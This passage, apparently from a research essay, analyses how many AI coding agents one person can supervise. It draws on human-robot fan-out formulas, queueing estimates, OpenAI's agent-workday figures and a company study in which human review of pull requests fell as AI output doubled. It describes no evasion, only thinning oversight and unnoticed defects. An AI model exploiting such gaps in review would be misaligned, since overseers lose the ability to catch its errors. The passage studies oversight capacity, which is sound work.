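In the earlier example, checking a 40-hour task every two hours took 8.5 hours of human time, so reviewing 166 such runs would take about 1,400 hours. Reviewing the same number of eight-hour tasks would take about 280 hours. Comparing conditions on the same tasks could reduce these numbers, since much of the variation in METR's data comes from differences between tasks. Measuring how long the tasks take people could take even more time. If three people each did thirty 40-hour tasks, they would need 3,600 hours in total.

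A company could run a cheaper experiment on real work. After users set a long task, its software could prompt a random subset of them to review the agent's progress halfway through. Random assignment would make the two groups similar, even though users still chose their own tasks. The company should compare everyone who was prompted, including those who ignored the prompt, with everyone who wasn't, because the people who respond may be unusually careful or worried about their task.

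Suppose the prompts raise the share of users who review their work midway from 20% to 60%, and the success rate rises from 50% to 54%. If the prompts affect success only by getting people to review the work, the benefit for those they persuaded is 4/0.4, or 10 percentage points. The company would still have to measure how long users spent reviewing. It would also need someone to check the finished work independently, because users who feel more involved may be more willing to call the result a success.

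## How many agents one person can supervise

While an agent works between check-ins, its reviewer can check other agents. The length of a check therefore affects how many agents one person can supervise, as well as how much human time each task takes.

Researchers who study robots took up this problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot stays effective when nobody attends to it (its neglect time) and how long a person takes to get it going again (the interaction time):

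fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A driver has to attend to a car almost constantly, so the car's neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is about one. For an AI agent, neglect time is how long the agent works on a segment, and interaction time is how long a check takes.

### Why faster agents don't raise a reviewer's output

In the 40-hour example, segments that would take a human two hours required the least reviewing, and each check took 18 minutes. If the agent works at four times human pace, it finishes a segment in 30 minutes, and the fan-out is (30 + 18)/18, or about 2.7. If its speed doubles, a segment takes 15 minutes and the fan-out falls to (15 + 18)/18, or about 1.8.

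The person gets just as much done in either case, because neither the pass rate nor the length of a check depends on the agent's speed. About 71% of segments pass review, so each 18-minute check produces an average of 1.41 hours of finished work, or 4.7 hours for every hour of review.

| Change to the example | Fan-out | Work accepted per hour of review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 4.7 h |
| The agent works twice as fast | 1.8 | 4.7 h |
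| The agent's half-life doubles to eight hours | 2.7 | 5.6 h |
| Each check takes nine minutes | 4.3 | 9.4 h |
| The person checks a random half of the segments | 4.3 | 11.4 h, but about one accepted segment in six is wrong |

The output rises only if the agents fail less often, or if the person reviews faster or reviews less. Fewer failures have a limited effect, because the person still has to read the correct work. Even an agent that never failed would reach only 6.7 hours with these segments.

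Fan-out by itself is a poor measure of productivity. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer, but the robot then reaches its target later. A faster agent finishes each task sooner, and the person has fewer tasks to keep in mind.

An experiment with simulated robots partly supports the prediction about speed. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people search mazes with more robots than they could use, and measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. Multiplying that number by the robots' speed gives a rough measure of the ground the robots covered.

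| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Speed × fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every obstacle | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| Stops at every obstacle | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

Tripling the speed of the simplest robots hardly changed how much ground they covered, as the formula predicts. The bouncing robots covered 1.8 times as much ground at five times the speed. Olsen and Wood suggest that people spent less effort on monitoring and switching when they had fewer robots to manage. Better navigation made a larger difference than speed. In another test, robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 5.11, compared with 1.46 for the simplest ones.

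### Queues, switching and unnoticed problems

The formula assumes that each agent finishes just as the reviewer becomes free. In practice, two agents may finish together, so one has to wait. The table applies a standard queueing model to the original example, with running and review times that vary randomly around averages of 30 and 18 minutes.

| Agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait for review | Finished work per hour |
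|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | None | 1.8 h |
| 2 | 66% | 7 min | 3.1 h |
| 3 | 84% | 16 min | 4.0 h |
| 4 | 94% | 29 min | 4.4 h |
| 5 | 98% | 44 min | 4.6 h |

The second agent adds 1.3 hours of finished work per hour, but the fifth adds only 0.2. Real times may vary less than the model assumes, which would shorten the queues.

A reviewer who is busy 98% of the time may also work less carefully. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the person in the example should supervise two agents. But the threshold comes from work such as controlling vehicles, and may be different for reviewing code.

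Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Twelve people then supervised four simulated military drones each. Drones waited when the operator was busy with another one, but much longer when the operator hadn't noticed they needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

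Including the waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators used. The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The largest delays came with a version that recommended schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble.

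Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough. An AI agent can also stop at a check-in and notify the reviewer, whereas a drone keeps flying, so unnoticed waits should be a smaller problem for agents that stop when they should. But an agent that heads in the wrong direction without stopping is much like the neglected drone.

Switching between agents takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of working out a robot's situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. In the example, the supervisor spends six of the 18 minutes in each check opening the work and remembering what it is for. If supervising several projects doubles those six minutes, each check takes 24 minutes and finished work per hour of review falls by a quarter, from 4.7 hours to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this time separately, because their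 software recorded when someone selected a drone but not when that person understood its situation.

People may also supervise fewer robots than they could because they misjudge the robots' ability. Someone who doesn't trust an agent, for example, will check it before it needs checking. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports that the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise at once), and that people fell further short of the maximum when they judged the robots' ability less accurately.

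Better tools can make supervising several agents easier. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 people tested software for planning, tracking and prioritising parallel coding sessions. With it, they ran more agents at once, completed more tickets and spent less effort keeping track of them. But some felt they knew the code less well once the software did the tracking, which could make their later reviews slower or less reliable.

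Developers also use agents to help supervise other agents. Before reading a change, one developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had agents check it for obvious mistakes, failed tests and departures from the specification, which can shorten the developer's own check. Another assigned agents to watch for others that had got stuck, which can reduce the time they wait unnoticed.

### What OpenAI's agent-workdays measure

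By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the people worked.

Running time doesn't measure how much work agents finish. An approach that takes an agent an afternoon adds as much to the total if someone later rejects it as it does if it succeeds. If agents did the same tasks twice as fast, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6, even though they had accomplished just as much.

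The ratio does limit how closely people can review the work. If researchers did nothing but review, they could spend an average of 60/3.1, or about 19 minutes, on each hour of agent running time. They also have other work, so the real figure is probably well below that. The agent in the example needs 36 minutes of review per hour. OpenAI's researchers must therefore review less often or more quickly than the person in the example, unless their agents produce less work per hour.

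OpenAI also reports that more researchers are running four or more agents at once. These figures include each day's peak and count subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its job. Someone who starts one agent that briefly divides its work among three others could therefore be counted, even if they review only one result.

Usage also varied widely between researchers. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day, while the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Spending isn't the same as running time, but the gap suggests that a minority of heavy users account for much of the 3.1 average.

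### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured output more directly, in a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

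The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same months and estimate that AI raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The company's data also illustrate why agent activity is a poor measure of output. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

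Reviewers could not keep up by working the same way as before.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
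| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many went without human review.

### Is review the limit, or did the company need less of it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce work faster than people can meaningfully review it, and several of the company's figures fit that view. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have approved most of the extra work without comment.

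Detailed review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge or rejection than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

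But output doubled despite human review. The company let more changes through with only a silent approval or an automated review, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than mainly more repairs.

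On this second reading, much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or automated reviewers may have replaced it adequately. Even when a change had no separate human reviewer, the developer who opened the pull request may have checked the agent's work first, but the data don't record such checks.

The evidence that people reviewed less is stronger than the evidence that this did no harm. The share of changes that are reverted can fall just because the total number of changes grows, and the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold. A revert requires somebody to notice the problem, so silent defects like those in the experiment by Dissanayake et al. would not be counted unless they later caused visible trouble. The study by He et al. had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain. The fall in the merge rate is ambiguous too, since developers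 may abandon more attempts when each one takes little effort.

I think the two readings are compatible. The amount of detailed review each person did hardly grew, and the company got past that limit by requiring less of it. To find out whether this let more errors through, the company could randomly assign some changes to detailed human review and others to automated review alone, then have independent experts look for defects in both groups. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of changes with serious defects would take about 430 changes in each group. At 18 minutes per change, the experts would need about 260 hours to review both groups.
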